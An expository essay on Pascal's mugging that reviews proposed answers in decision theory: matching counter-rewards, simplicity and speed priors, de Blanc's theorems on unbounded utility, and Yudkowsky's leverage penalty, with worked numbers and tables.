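Hiller and Hasan's Pascal won't name a probability until he has heard the reward. The mugger therefore asks for a function that covers every possible reward, and Pascal suggests that the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss is

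1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

| Days promised | Probability | Expected days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.0000005 |
| 1 million | about 1 in a trillion | just under 0.000001 |
| 10^18 | about 1 in 10^24 | just under 0.000001 |

However much the mugger promises, the offer is worth less than a millionth of a day. To value the deal before hearing the promise, Pascal also assigns a probability of 1/2^x to a promise of x days. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then about two billionths of a day (the paper gives about one billionth).

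The mugger now introduces his boss. For any promise of x days, 2^x colleagues will silently make Pascal the same promise, and each is as likely to keep it as the mugger is. This multiplies the value of each possible promise by 2^x, which exactly offsets the 1/2^x chance that the mugger makes it. The expected value becomes the sum of

x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The terms rise towards a millionth of a day instead of shrinking. Just over a million of them add up to a full day, and the whole sum is infinite. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being serious, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite.

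The mugger doesn't need the infinite sum. Suppose he promises 84 days, and 2^84 colleagues do the same. By Pascal's own figures, including the division by 1,000 quadrillion, the promises are together worth about one and a half days, so Pascal should pay.

Pascal's mistake is to apply a fixed discount to a claim that grows with x. A story about 2^84 generous colleagues is much more extravagant than a story about two. Also, 2^x promises of x days amount to a single promise of x × 2^x days. If he had applied his function to that total, the package would never have been worth even a millionth of a day.

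He does something similar by replacing x with 2^x in the function, so that the chance of each promise coming true is now

1 / (10^6 × (2^x + 1,000))

He also divides by 10 quadrillion for his doubts about the colleagues. The sum is now finite, about 5 × 10^-24 of a day by these figures, although the paper gives 10^-25. But once the mugger has named x, the package is worth about x/10^22 days, so Pascal would still hand over his wallet for a promise of more than 10^22 days. The sum was small because Pascal had treated such a promise as almost impossible before he heard it.

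### Four answers and their costs

The mugger complains that the new function is ad hoc. Pascal was content with the old one until it implied that he should pay, and he admits that his only reason for the new one is that he wants a finite sum. He concludes that he has four options.

| Pascal's answer | Cost |
|---|---|
| Give a minimum probability that covers every promise | The mugger promises enough to outweigh it |
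| Let the probability fall as fast as the reward rises | The colleagues make the sum infinite, as in the St Petersburg game |
| Let it fall much faster, and revise it whenever the mugger adds to the story | He has no independent reason for the function |
| Refuse to give any probabilities | He has no reason to refuse here and not elsewhere |

Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game. A casino needs a coin and some evidence that it can pay, while the mugger needs only a possibility that Pascal can't rule out. The offer is also always available, because anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly the mugger and hand over their wallet in the hope of an unspoken reward.

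The charge of being ad hoc is only partly fair. Pascal may revise his probabilities when he learns about the boss, since he had assumed he was dealing with one mugger when he gave his first function. But he can't choose whatever probabilities let him keep his wallet, because the new ones should follow from what he already believed about such stories. He needs a reason to find large rewards less credible. A preference for simple hypotheses won't provide one, since an enormous number can have a short description, but a penalty on claims of enormous influence might.

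### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan give their own answer through a stranger who has been watching. Pascal has considered only what might happen if he pays, but his decision also depends on what might happen if he refuses. One of the mugger's colleagues might come up and give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. This is outlandish, but so is the mugger's offer, and Pascal has agreed not to give zero probability to anything possible. If the two stories have the same probability and the same reward, they add the same expected value to paying and to refusing. The only remaining difference is the wallet, so he should keep it.

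The argument adapts the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which points out that for every god who rewards believers there could be another who rewards unbelievers. According to Hiller and Hasan, the mugger tricks Pascal into counting the remote rewards for paying while overlooking the matching rewards for refusing.

Pascal first defends the match by saying that all stories that overturn the laws of nature are about equally improbable. The mugger objects that a story with two strange events should be less probable than a story with only one of them. The stranger therefore makes a weaker claim, that for each far-fetched outcome of paying, there is a far-fetched outcome of refusing with the same probability and reward. If Pascal gives up the wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it is just as likely to grow wings and land in his own.

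This approach differs from ignoring small probabilities. Pascal still counts the slight risk that a car journey will worsen climate change, because driving is more likely to make things worse than better. The approach also avoids the splitting problem that discounting faced. If the mugger divides the risk that he will knock Pascal out into countless tiny risks, each for a different quadrillionth of a second, moving away still lowers every one of them. None of them cancels, so Pascal takes several steps back.

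### How exact the balance has to be

Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of answer in his version of *Pascal's Mugging*. He argued that infinite rewards are easy to cancel because infinities are all the same size, whereas finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match. When the rewards are vast enough, even a tiny mismatch determines the decision. His mugger threatens to kill so many people that even a difference in probability of 2^-googolplex would leave the expected loss practically as large as the threat, as a comment below the post points out.

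The problem also arises with Bostrom's much smaller numbers. Suppose Pascal has a 10^-16 chance of getting the promised reward if he pays and a slightly lower chance if he refuses. The table shows how large the difference between these chances can be before he should pay.

| Days promised | Largest gap at which Pascal can keep his wallet |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1% |
| 10^20 | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 10^30 | 1 part in 10^14 |
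| 10^100 | 1 part in 10^84 |

A rough balance is enough to justify refusing Bostrom's original offer, but the mugger can always raise the reward until a rough balance is no longer enough.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour applies the problem to ordinary choices. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal's to buy him a pint. The stranger says the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish one in time to stop a plague that would wipe out humanity. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint would save ten lives on average. He objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the paper says 200), so he buys the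 pint.

The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes will be like this. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally strange story in favour of that shop. Its pale blue packaging might calm some future leader, while the other shop's bright orange might provoke a rash decision. He suggests treating the risks as equal. The mugger replies that having a story for each side doesn't make the stories equally probable, and that the smallest difference in probability is enough to settle the choice. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, a difference of one in 10 quadrillion is worth one life in expectation.

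Hiller and Hasan accept that their argument answers Balfour only where the risks match. They think at least some do, but defer giving their reasons. Their car journey example makes that claim harder to defend, because if Pascal should count the slight net risk from his exhaust fumes, he should also count any slight net risk from meeting the envoy.

Infinite sums create a further difficulty for Hiller and Hasan, who let Pascal ignore a series of remote rewards if he can pair each one with a reward on the other side. Suppose refusing offers exactly the same infinite series as the mugger and his colleagues did, with terms that approach a millionth of a day. If Pascal pairs the terms in order, the difference is zero. But he could also pair each term for refusing with the term two million places further along in the series for paying. Paying is then better by exactly two days, which is more than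 the wallet is worth. Hiller and Hasan could reply that identical terms are the natural pairs. That is reasonable, but expected utility theory adds up each option's total and has no rule for pairing terms, so they would have to add one to the theory they want to preserve.

### Evidence that favours one side

The mugger can reply that he has given his word, while nobody has promised Pascal anything for refusing. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about a similar point. One argued that a threat to kill people unless the victim pays gives no reason to expect a better result from paying, since the mugger might kill the people anyway. Another found it very implausible that such a threat is no evidence at all that the mugger will carry it out.

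Hiller and Hasan use Bayes's rule to argue that the mugger's behaviour counts against him. A being with almost unlimited power would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet, while an ordinary swindler would want it. The attempted mugging is therefore less likely if the mugger has such power than if he doesn't, so it should make Pascal more doubtful that he does. This contradicts Bostrom's mugger, who says that his word must count at least a little in his favour.

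The argument is convincing about the powers, but it doesn't show that the rewards for paying and refusing are equally likely. Suppose the attempted mugging lowers the probability of the powers a thousandfold, from 10^-16 to 10^-19, and that a mugger with the powers would be 60% likely to reward Pascal for paying and 40% likely to reward him for refusing. The probability of a reward is then 2 × 10^-20 higher if he pays. Bostrom's offer of 10^18 days makes paying worth only a fiftieth of a day more than refusing, so Pascal keeps his wallet, but he should pay for any promise above 5 × 10^19 days. If the percentages were reversed, he would be right to refuse, but mainly because a mugger with the powers might reward him for refusing.

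The stranger admits that some of these far-fetched outcomes may objectively be more likely than others. He says only that Pascal has no reason to give either side a higher total, and that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer. But lacking a reason to favour one side doesn't give Pascal a reason to think the two sides exactly equal. If his probabilities are equal, even very weak new evidence will upset the balance, and a mugger can supply some by continuing to talk. If his probabilities are too vague to compare, expected utility theory doesn't tell him what to do.

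Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, changes the rule instead, and doesn't need the two sides to match. In this version the mugger names the reward first, so Pascal doesn't make the mistake of speaking too soon. Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who, in exchange for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's and reject the mugger's. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits our understanding of how the world works. Magic fits only models of the world that we hardly believe, and Kaczmarek argues that we may ignore outcomes that depend entirely on such models. A mugger who keeps raising the reward must eventually promise something that no ordinary person could deliver, and Pascal may then ignore the offer.

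This still requires a threshold of belief below which we can ignore a model. It also doesn't help Pascal in Balfour's pub example. He still has to buy the pint, because the plague, the vaccine and the unpaid electricity bill are all compatible with ordinary physics.

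## A prior that favours simple hypotheses

The only reason Pascal could give for his probabilities was that they let him keep his wallet, but computer scientists have a general method for choosing priors that ignores what anyone stands to gain. The method turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, into a formula. A hypothesis counts as simple if a short computer program can generate what it predicts, and a hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long starts with a probability of about 2^-k. Each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

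Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) explains it using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The machine reads its program from the tosses of a fair coin, which spell out a given k-bit program with probability 2^-k. The probabilities of all the programs can't add up to more than 1, because no program is the beginning of another. The prior probability of a series of observations is the chance that the machine's output begins with that series.

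There are good reasons, unrelated to muggers, to adopt such a prior. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, gives the example of gravity. Nobody has watched an apple fall in another galaxy, but one law for all apples is simpler than separate laws for the apples we can't see. If the data come from any probability distribution that a computer can calculate, the prior's predictions are also guaranteed to converge on the correct ones, and the total expected error stays finite however long the series continues.

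### Short names for enormous numbers

The trouble, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal’s Mugging*, is that a promise can grow in size much faster than its description grows in length. His examples use Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of powers about 7.6 trillion threes high

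A tower of only five threes is larger than a googolplex. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) illustrates this growth with towers of tens. The digits of 10↑↑3 would fill a stack of paper a thousand feet high, and 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

Suppose a programming language understands powers and arrows, and each typed character takes 8 bits.

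| Number | Characters | Bits | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^100 | 6 | 48 | 1 in 280 trillion |
| A googolplex, 10^10^100 | 9 | 72 | 1 in 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 5 | 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

The largest number has the shortest name, so it has the highest probability. A mugger's full story takes many more bits to describe than the number does. Yudkowsky notes that "magic powers" is a short phrase for a complicated hypothesis, in which our world is a simulation and the mugger is in touch with whoever runs it. But the length of that story doesn't depend on the number the mugger names. A million-bit story divides the probability by about 10^301,030, and dividing a googolplex by that removes only 301,030 of its 10^100 zeros.

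Because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, large numbers must on average be improbable in proportion to their size, but some can be far more probable than others of similar size. There are 9 × 10^100 whole numbers with 101 digits, so their average probability can't be above 1 in 9 × 10^100. A typical one has no pattern in its digits, so a program has to spell it out in about 335 bits, and its probability is close to that average. But 10^100 also has 101 digits, and its probability is about 2^-48, roughly 10^86 times that of a typical 101-digit number. The probabilities can still add up to no more than 1 because such exceptions are rare. At most 2^48 numbers can have a probability of 2^-48 or more.

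The priors in the opening example fell smoothly, in proportion to 1/n^a, and the sum stayed finite when a was large enough. A simplicity prior has spikes at the simple numbers, and the mugger can choose to promise one of those. Pascal would have good reason to doubt a promise of some patternless 101-digit number of happy days, but much less reason to doubt a promise of a googolplex.

### De Blanc's theorems

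De Blanc turned this observation into a theorem in 2007. An idealized agent gives whole numbers to an unknown environment, which returns a whole number each time. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input.
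- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive floor that the probability never falls below. A simplicity prior meets this condition.
- Utility depends only on the number that the environment returns, has no limit, and is computable.

The expected utility of every untried input then does not converge. A bounded utility function always gives a finite sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities in this setting if and only if it is bounded.

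The proof depends on a function that outgrows every computable function. Its best-known relatives are the busy beaver numbers. The nth one is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n rules can take before it halts, counting only machines that do halt. Quanta Magazine lists the first five as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Nobody knows the sixth, but Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(6)* records a six-rule machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. (Reading from the right, 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, the next number is a tower with that many tens, and the last is a tower with *that* many.)

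We can count the bits needed to describe such a machine. For each symbol the machine might read, 0 or 1, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move, and which rule to follow next or whether to halt. A six-rule machine therefore requires 12 choices, each from 28 options, which takes 58 bits, or just over seven typed characters. The five-rule champion takes 46 bits. The extra 12 bits make a six-rule machine about 4,000 times less probable, while the running time grows from 47 million steps to a number with too many digits for any physical object to hold.

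De Blanc uses a similar function, B(n), which is the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list returns for the new input. The proof has four steps.

1. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it didn't. Then some computable function F would never be smaller than B. We could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and returns F(p) + 1. By definition B(p) is at least as large as this program's output, so B(p) is greater than F(p), which is a contradiction.
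2. For each program in the list, construct an environment that repeats every result the agent has already seen. For the new input, it returns a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output.
3. The floor under the probability of these environments is computable, and so is 1 divided by that floor. B therefore exceeds 1 divided by the floor infinitely often. Each time, some environment has a utility at least as large as 1 divided by its probability, so it contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, or at most −1 if the utility is negative.
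4. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't settle on a finite number.

A plainer version of the argument uses a genie who runs a program X and creates an outcome whose utility equals X's output. Describing the genie takes a fixed number of bits, so each bit added to X halves the hypothesis's probability, while the largest possible output grows like the busy beaver numbers. A steeper penalty, such as 2^-(2^k), doesn't help, because these numbers outgrow the inverse of any penalty that a computer can calculate.

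Ignoring small probabilities makes the sum finite, because only finitely many programs are short enough to count. But the answer is extremely sensitive to the threshold. Suppose the genie saves one life for each step that a Turing machine takes, and leave out the bits that describe the genie. A threshold just low enough to include every five-rule machine limits the prize to 47 million lives. Lowering it by a factor of about 4,000 also includes the six-rule record holder. The choice of threshold mattered far less in the St Petersburg game.

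In 2009 de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives forever, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable floor, and may include other environments. The utility function needn't be computable, as long as for any target there is some finite run of perceptions from which a program can determine that utility will end up above the target. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and if harms are unlimited in the same way, it is always undefined.

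Gathering more evidence doesn't help the agent, because the troublesome environments reproduce everything it has perceived so far and deliver their enormous utilities later. Bayes's rule therefore never lowers their probability.

### Changing the utility function

The 2009 paper ends with a list of assumptions that one could give up. De Blanc considers perhaps the most questionable to be that utility depends only on perceptions. This is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

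If utility depends on something other than the agent's perceptions, the theorem no longer applies directly, but a similar argument often does. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* considers an agent that values all happy lives equally. One possible world is a program that contains a recording of everything the agent has observed and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits and the rest of the program takes a fixed C bits, so the prior probability is about 2^-C/m. When m = 3, this world adds 2^-C times a third of 3↑↑↑3 lives to the expected value, and the contributions increase without limit as m grows. The argument assumes that part of the program's computation is the real world and the rest is scratch paper, which the paper calls a strange claim. The argument does show that caring about people instead of perceptions isn't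 enough to keep the expected value finite.

The second possibility is a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example is an agent that values complexity, so the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but de Blanc says every policy still has a finite expected utility.

That holds for the paper's example prior, which gives the ith program in a list a weight of 2^-i, but it fails for the usual simplicity prior. An environment that just displays the number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to describe, so its probability is at least roughly 1/(n (log₂ n)²). For most n, the complexity of the display is about log₂ n. Multiplying the probability by the complexity shows that each such environment contributes at least about 1/(n log₂ n), and the sum of these contributions grows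 very slowly to infinity.

A utility function that grows even more slowly can have a finite expectation under a simplicity prior without having a ceiling. One example sets the utility of saving n lives to the smallest number of rules with which a Turing machine can run for at least n steps and then halt. But saving 108 lives and saving 47 million then both have a utility of 5, and every number of lives from slightly above that to beyond 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 has a utility of 6. Someone who objects to a ceiling because every life matters equally is unlikely to prefer this function.

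De Blanc thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in effect make the same choice in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a simplicity prior, and replace its rewards with a more general utility function. They require this function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of the agent's history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. If each step allows only finitely many actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function has a highest and a lowest value, so it is bounded.

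They require continuity to ensure that a best policy exists, which a ceiling alone doesn't guarantee. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Utility never reaches 1, but the agent always does better by waiting one more step, and if it waits for ever it gets nothing.

Some programs in the prior stop making predictions partway through. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a different rule, under which the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and values each policy by the worst-case assignment of that probability. This rule can still give an infinite value when utility is unbounded, so it doesn't replace a bounded utility function.

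### Penalizing long computations

De Blanc's remaining suggestion is to use fewer hypotheses. If an agent drops some computable environments altogether, no evidence could ever persuade it that it lives in one of them. A less drastic option is to keep them all but give less probability to those that need a lot of computing. Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002, and Filan and colleagues study a variant that gives a k-bit program with a running time of t steps a weight of (2^-k)/t. A running time of a million steps then lowers a program's weight about as much as 20 extra bits of length.

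This prior escapes de Blanc's theorems because a short program can run for as long as a busy beaver, so the probabilities no longer have a computable lower bound. It also defeats Yudkowsky's mugger. Suppose utility equals the number of lives and simulating a life takes at least one step. A program that simulates N lives then runs for at least N steps, so it contributes at most N × 2^-k/N = 2^-k to expected utility. These contributions sum to at most 1, and rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 only multiplies that sum by a constant. The mugger's offer of 3↑↑↑3 lives therefore adds almost nothing to expected utility.

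But this penalty works only if utility grows no faster than running time. If utility were the square of the number of lives, a program that needed one step per life would contribute N × 2^-k, and the sum would diverge again. The penalty also fails for an agent whose utility is the number it reads on a screen. A program can print L ones in about L steps, and in binary those digits represent nearly 2^L.

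A penalty for memory is even weaker. A program can simulate one life, erase it and reuse the space for the next, so simulating N lives takes only about log₂ N more bits of memory than simulating one, to keep count. Dividing the probability by the amount of memory therefore leaves the sum infinite. The probability would have to halve with every extra bit of memory to have the same effect as the penalty for time.

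The form of the time penalty also matters. Schmidhuber's general postulate is that everything a computer can't produce within t steps has a total probability of at most about 1/t, and Filan and colleagues prove that their prior satisfies it. The postulate alone doesn't guarantee a finite expected value, because it allows a chance of 1/n that at least n lives are at stake. The prior with a = 2 in the opening example behaved this way, and the sum grew slowly but without limit.

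In 2007 Yudkowsky considered penalties for time and memory and called them "a hack that solves the problem", but he worried that they might not be true. Simulating a rough version of one person's mind takes far less computation than simulating the quantum physics of a universe, so an agent with such a prior might conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. If an ordinary computer needs about 2^n steps to simulate n quantum particles, then a universe of 10^80 particles gets the same penalty as a program with 10^80 extra bits, which is far more bits than a program would need to record everything a person has ever seen.

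Schmidhuber accepts such consequences and states them as predictions. If a computer with limited resources generates our universe, the chance that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^-n. He also predicts that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, must come from some fast program that we haven't discovered, and that large quantum computers will not work well. These predictions are testable, which counts in the theory's favour, but they are strong claims about physics to accept just to justify refusing a mugger.

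The speed prior has some support as a method of prediction. Filan and colleagues show that if a fixed rule generates the data and a computer can follow that rule reasonably quickly, their prior leads to only a logarithmic number of errors. That guarantee doesn't extend to a world that is slow to compute, the kind of world the painted backdrop is supposed to explain away.

### Blaming the prior or the utilities

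De Blanc's theorems prove that an agent with this kind of prior and an unbounded computable utility function can't rank its options by expected utility. They don't prove whether the prior, the utility function or the expected-utility rule is mistaken.

One argument for changing the utilities is that probabilities shouldn't depend on what somebody wants. Under the speed prior, the sum was finite for someone who valued lives equally but infinite for someone who valued them by the square of their number. If the second person has to adopt a steeper prior, the two must disagree about how large the world is likely to be, even with the same evidence, only because they value different things. Bounding utility lets them keep the same prior.

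Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can reply that we have reason to trust the simplicity prior only where it affects predictions, because its guarantees concern how well it predicts the next observation. The worlds in de Blanc's proof agree with ordinary physics about everything observed so far, and dividing their probabilities by 3↑↑↑3 would make almost no difference to predictions about tomorrow. The prior's past success therefore can't establish that 2^-k is the right probability for a world in which one person's five dollars decides the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. It can't establish a lower probability either, so the defender of unbounded utility still needs a reason to divide by such an enormous number. The most promising candidate is how unusual it would be for one person to have that much influence.

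## A prior that penalizes large influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason in a 2007 response to *Pascal's Mugging*, quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. He proposed that cases where many people suffer should have "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". Few people can have power over everybody else, so anyone who seems to have it should start out doubting it. A prior with a leverage penalty builds in this doubt by making a hypothesis less probable in proportion to how many others one agent could affect if it were true.

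Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) turns the idea into a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any event, and that at most ten events can decide any person's fate. Then at most 100 people decide each person's fate, so a population of N contains at most 100N pairs of a decider and someone whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fates of X others accounts for X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100N/X such people. A randomly chosen person has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them. The 100 hardly matters when X is vast, so we can call the chance 1/X.

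The argument makes it improbable that you are the one person in a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people whose five dollars decides what happens to all the rest. It doesn't make the universe itself improbable, since the probability of a population that large can still depend on how simple the universe is to describe.

### How much evidence it takes

The penalty seems severe even for people in our position. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10^80 century-long lives, and that whether those lives exist depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far. With ten decisive events per life, the chance of being one of those humans is about 10^12/10^80, or 10^-68.

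But evidence can overcome a prior of 10^-68. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 226 doublings multiply them by about 10^68. Looking around an ordinary room on Earth provides that much evidence, as long as hardly any of the other 10^80 lives include the same experience. The table shows how long the evidence would take to arrive if every bit counted and the brain received a megabit a second, which is Yudkowsky's rough figure for vision.

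| Influence | Prior | Bits needed for even odds | Time at a megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides a quadrillion lives | 1 in 10^15 | 50 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| Humanity so far decides 10^80 lives | 1 in 10^68 | 226 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| One person decides a googolplex lives | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 | 10^87 years |

Nobody could ever collect enough evidence for the last row. Yudkowsky says that a century of experience could never have a likelihood ratio above 10^10^26. His assumptions, that a person receives a megabit a second and that each bit has a likelihood ratio of at most a trillion to one, give only about 10^(4 × 10^16). Both figures are negligible beside a googolplex, which is 10^10^100.

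Branwen objects that the penalty makes us far too pessimistic at first about global warming. Trillions of future people may feel the effects of what we do, so the prior probability that we can do anything about it would be about one in a trillion. But overcoming a prior that low takes only 40 bits of evidence, and ordinary evidence about when we live provides that much.

Branwen's other objection, that the universe may be infinite, is harder to answer. In an infinite population, everyone could decide the fate of a thousand later people, without any two people deciding the fate of the same person. Each person would then have a thousand times as much influence over others as others have over them, which can't be true of everyone in a finite population. Yudkowsky replies that if the problems arise only with infinity, perhaps infinity is at fault, but this doesn't help someone who thinks the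 universe may well be infinite.

### A hole in the sky

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a stranger who claims to be a "Matrix Lord" running our world as a simulation, and who offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. A passer-by refuses, because the chance of having so much influence is only one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears a hole in the sky and offers to rearrange the planets as well. The passer-by now accepts that the stranger may be a Matrix Lord, but still gives the promise practically no chance of being true, because it is always more likely that the passer-by's neurons misfired and produced the whole scene.

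The passer-by turns out to be a physicist. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. The physicist concludes that the equations must be false, because they would give people now on Earth too much influence.

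The colleague asks whether her actions might cancel out exactly and make no difference to that future. The physicist answers that only about 100 billion people will have lived before it begins, so each of them probably has at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over it. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still far too much influence for the penalty to allow.

Hanson's argument rules out accepting the equations while believing that one is really among the few early humans on whom the future depends. The physicist could still accept the equations and conclude that this life on Earth is a hallucination, since a universe with a googolplex people would contain many who hallucinate such a life. But the telescope data would then be part of the hallucination, and the physicist would lose the reason for accepting the equations.

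Yudkowsky offers a partial answer for the passer-by. Suppose the stranger promises N lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the promise is genuine than if it is not. Seeing the hole raises the probability that the promise is genuine from 1/N to 10^9/N. Multiplying by N lives gives a billion expected lives for five dollars, so the passer-by should pay. N cancels out, so the offer is worth the same whether the stranger promises 3↑↑↑3 lives or 3↑↑↑4. A mugger can no longer win by naming a larger number and has to provide stronger evidence.

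The passer-by is acting sensibly but in an odd state of mind, handing over the money while almost completely certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky admits that the reasoning makes him nervous.

The penalty also depends on how the mugger describes the stakes. A comment on *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that the penalty doesn't apply to a threat to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky's argument also works if we count nodes in a causal network instead of people. That might cover this threat, but only if such intense suffering needs an equally large network.

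### Why simplicity still has to count

Under the leverage penalty alone, a mugger with no evidence still offers a 1/N chance of saving N lives, or one expected life saved for five dollars. That is 200 times better than the $1,000 per life in Kaas's comparison of charities. Yudkowsky imagines a customer who haggles until the mugger agrees to save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one expected life.

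The sum of expected values over all possible promises also diverges. If saving N lives has a probability of 1/N for every N, each promise contributes N × 1/N = 1, and the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. The probabilities don't add up to a finite number either.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior. A hypothesis that takes k bits to describe and gives one person influence over N lives now has a probability of about 2^-k/N. It contributes 2^-k to the expected number of lives, and these contributions add up to at most 1. Evidence can't make the sum diverge again, because evidence that had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing can multiply the probability of any hypothesis, and so the total, by at most a billion.

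The speed prior produced a similar cancellation by dividing by running time. The leverage penalty divides by influence instead, so it gives us no reason to doubt that distant galaxies are real.

The combined prior makes the passer-by harder to persuade. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the offer is initially worth 2^-100 of a life. Evidence favoring the story by a billion to one raises this to less than 10^-21 of a life, which still isn't worth five dollars. The passer-by needs about 100 bits of evidence before the offer is worth one life, but a person could collect that much.

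Yudkowsky also asks what sort of world would make both penalties correct. His best guess is a multiverse in which every program runs, each universe has an amount of reality that depends on how short its program is, and its inhabitants share that amount. He calls this amount "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it. He presents the combined prior as his best current idea for an AI, but says the problem is far from solved.

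### Evidence that we only imagine

A common argument against extremely small priors is that if some possible experience would convince us that the mugger was honest, Bayes's rule limits how small our prior can have been.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, puts numbers on this. A mugger leads someone through a portal on an adventure that lasts several days, exactly as promised. The rival explanation is that the person is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random movements of particles have assembled by chance, complete with false memories. Suppose the person ends up thinking that the mugger's story is the more probable of the two. Then

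P(honest) × P(adventure, if honest) > P(brain) × P(adventure, if a brain)

Kokotajlo estimates the probability of the brain at e^(−10^66) and the probability that it would have this particular adventure at 2^(−10^12). Because the adventure's probability if the mugger is honest can't be above 1, the prior probability that the mugger is honest must have been at least about 10^-(4.3 × 10^65), which is vastly greater than one in a googolplex. If the rival explanation is instead that a whole star system assembled by chance, with probability e^(−10^100), the minimum is still far above one in a googolplex.

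A defender of the leverage penalty can deny that the adventure should convince anyone. If the mugger's universe contains a googolplex people, and even one in 10^(4.3 × 10^65) of them hallucinates such an adventure, then almost everyone who seems to have had one is hallucinating. So the argument shows that we can't both accept the penalty and let the adventure convince us.

Yudkowsky would refuse a mugger who had no evidence, but if the mugger made the sky open, Yudkowsky would question whether his prior had been right. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs should meet a ten-billion-to-one surprise only about once in ten billion days, so a surprise that large suggests a mistake in the prior. The mugger objects that Yudkowsky can work this out in advance and should change his prior now. Yudkowsky replies that only real evidence counts, because if imagined evidence could raise the probability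 of any hypothesis, the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Yudkowsky admits this is incoherent, but blames limited computing power. Someone might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then see a lemma that makes it easy to prove and raise the figure to 91%. The axioms always implied the theorem, but the person hadn't noticed. Yudkowsky thinks a hole in the sky could show him a similar mistake.

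Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that the comparison fails, because thinking of the lemma is enough to change the probability of the theorem, and thinking about the hole in the sky should likewise be enough to change the probability that the mugger is honest. Suppose we would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest if the sky opened, and there is a 10^-12 chance that it will open. The mugger's chance of being honest must then already be at least 10^-15. Mennen also points out that a human brain can't consider as many as 10^10^26 separate hypotheses, so the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 can't force a person to give any hypothesis they consider a probability below 10^-10^26.

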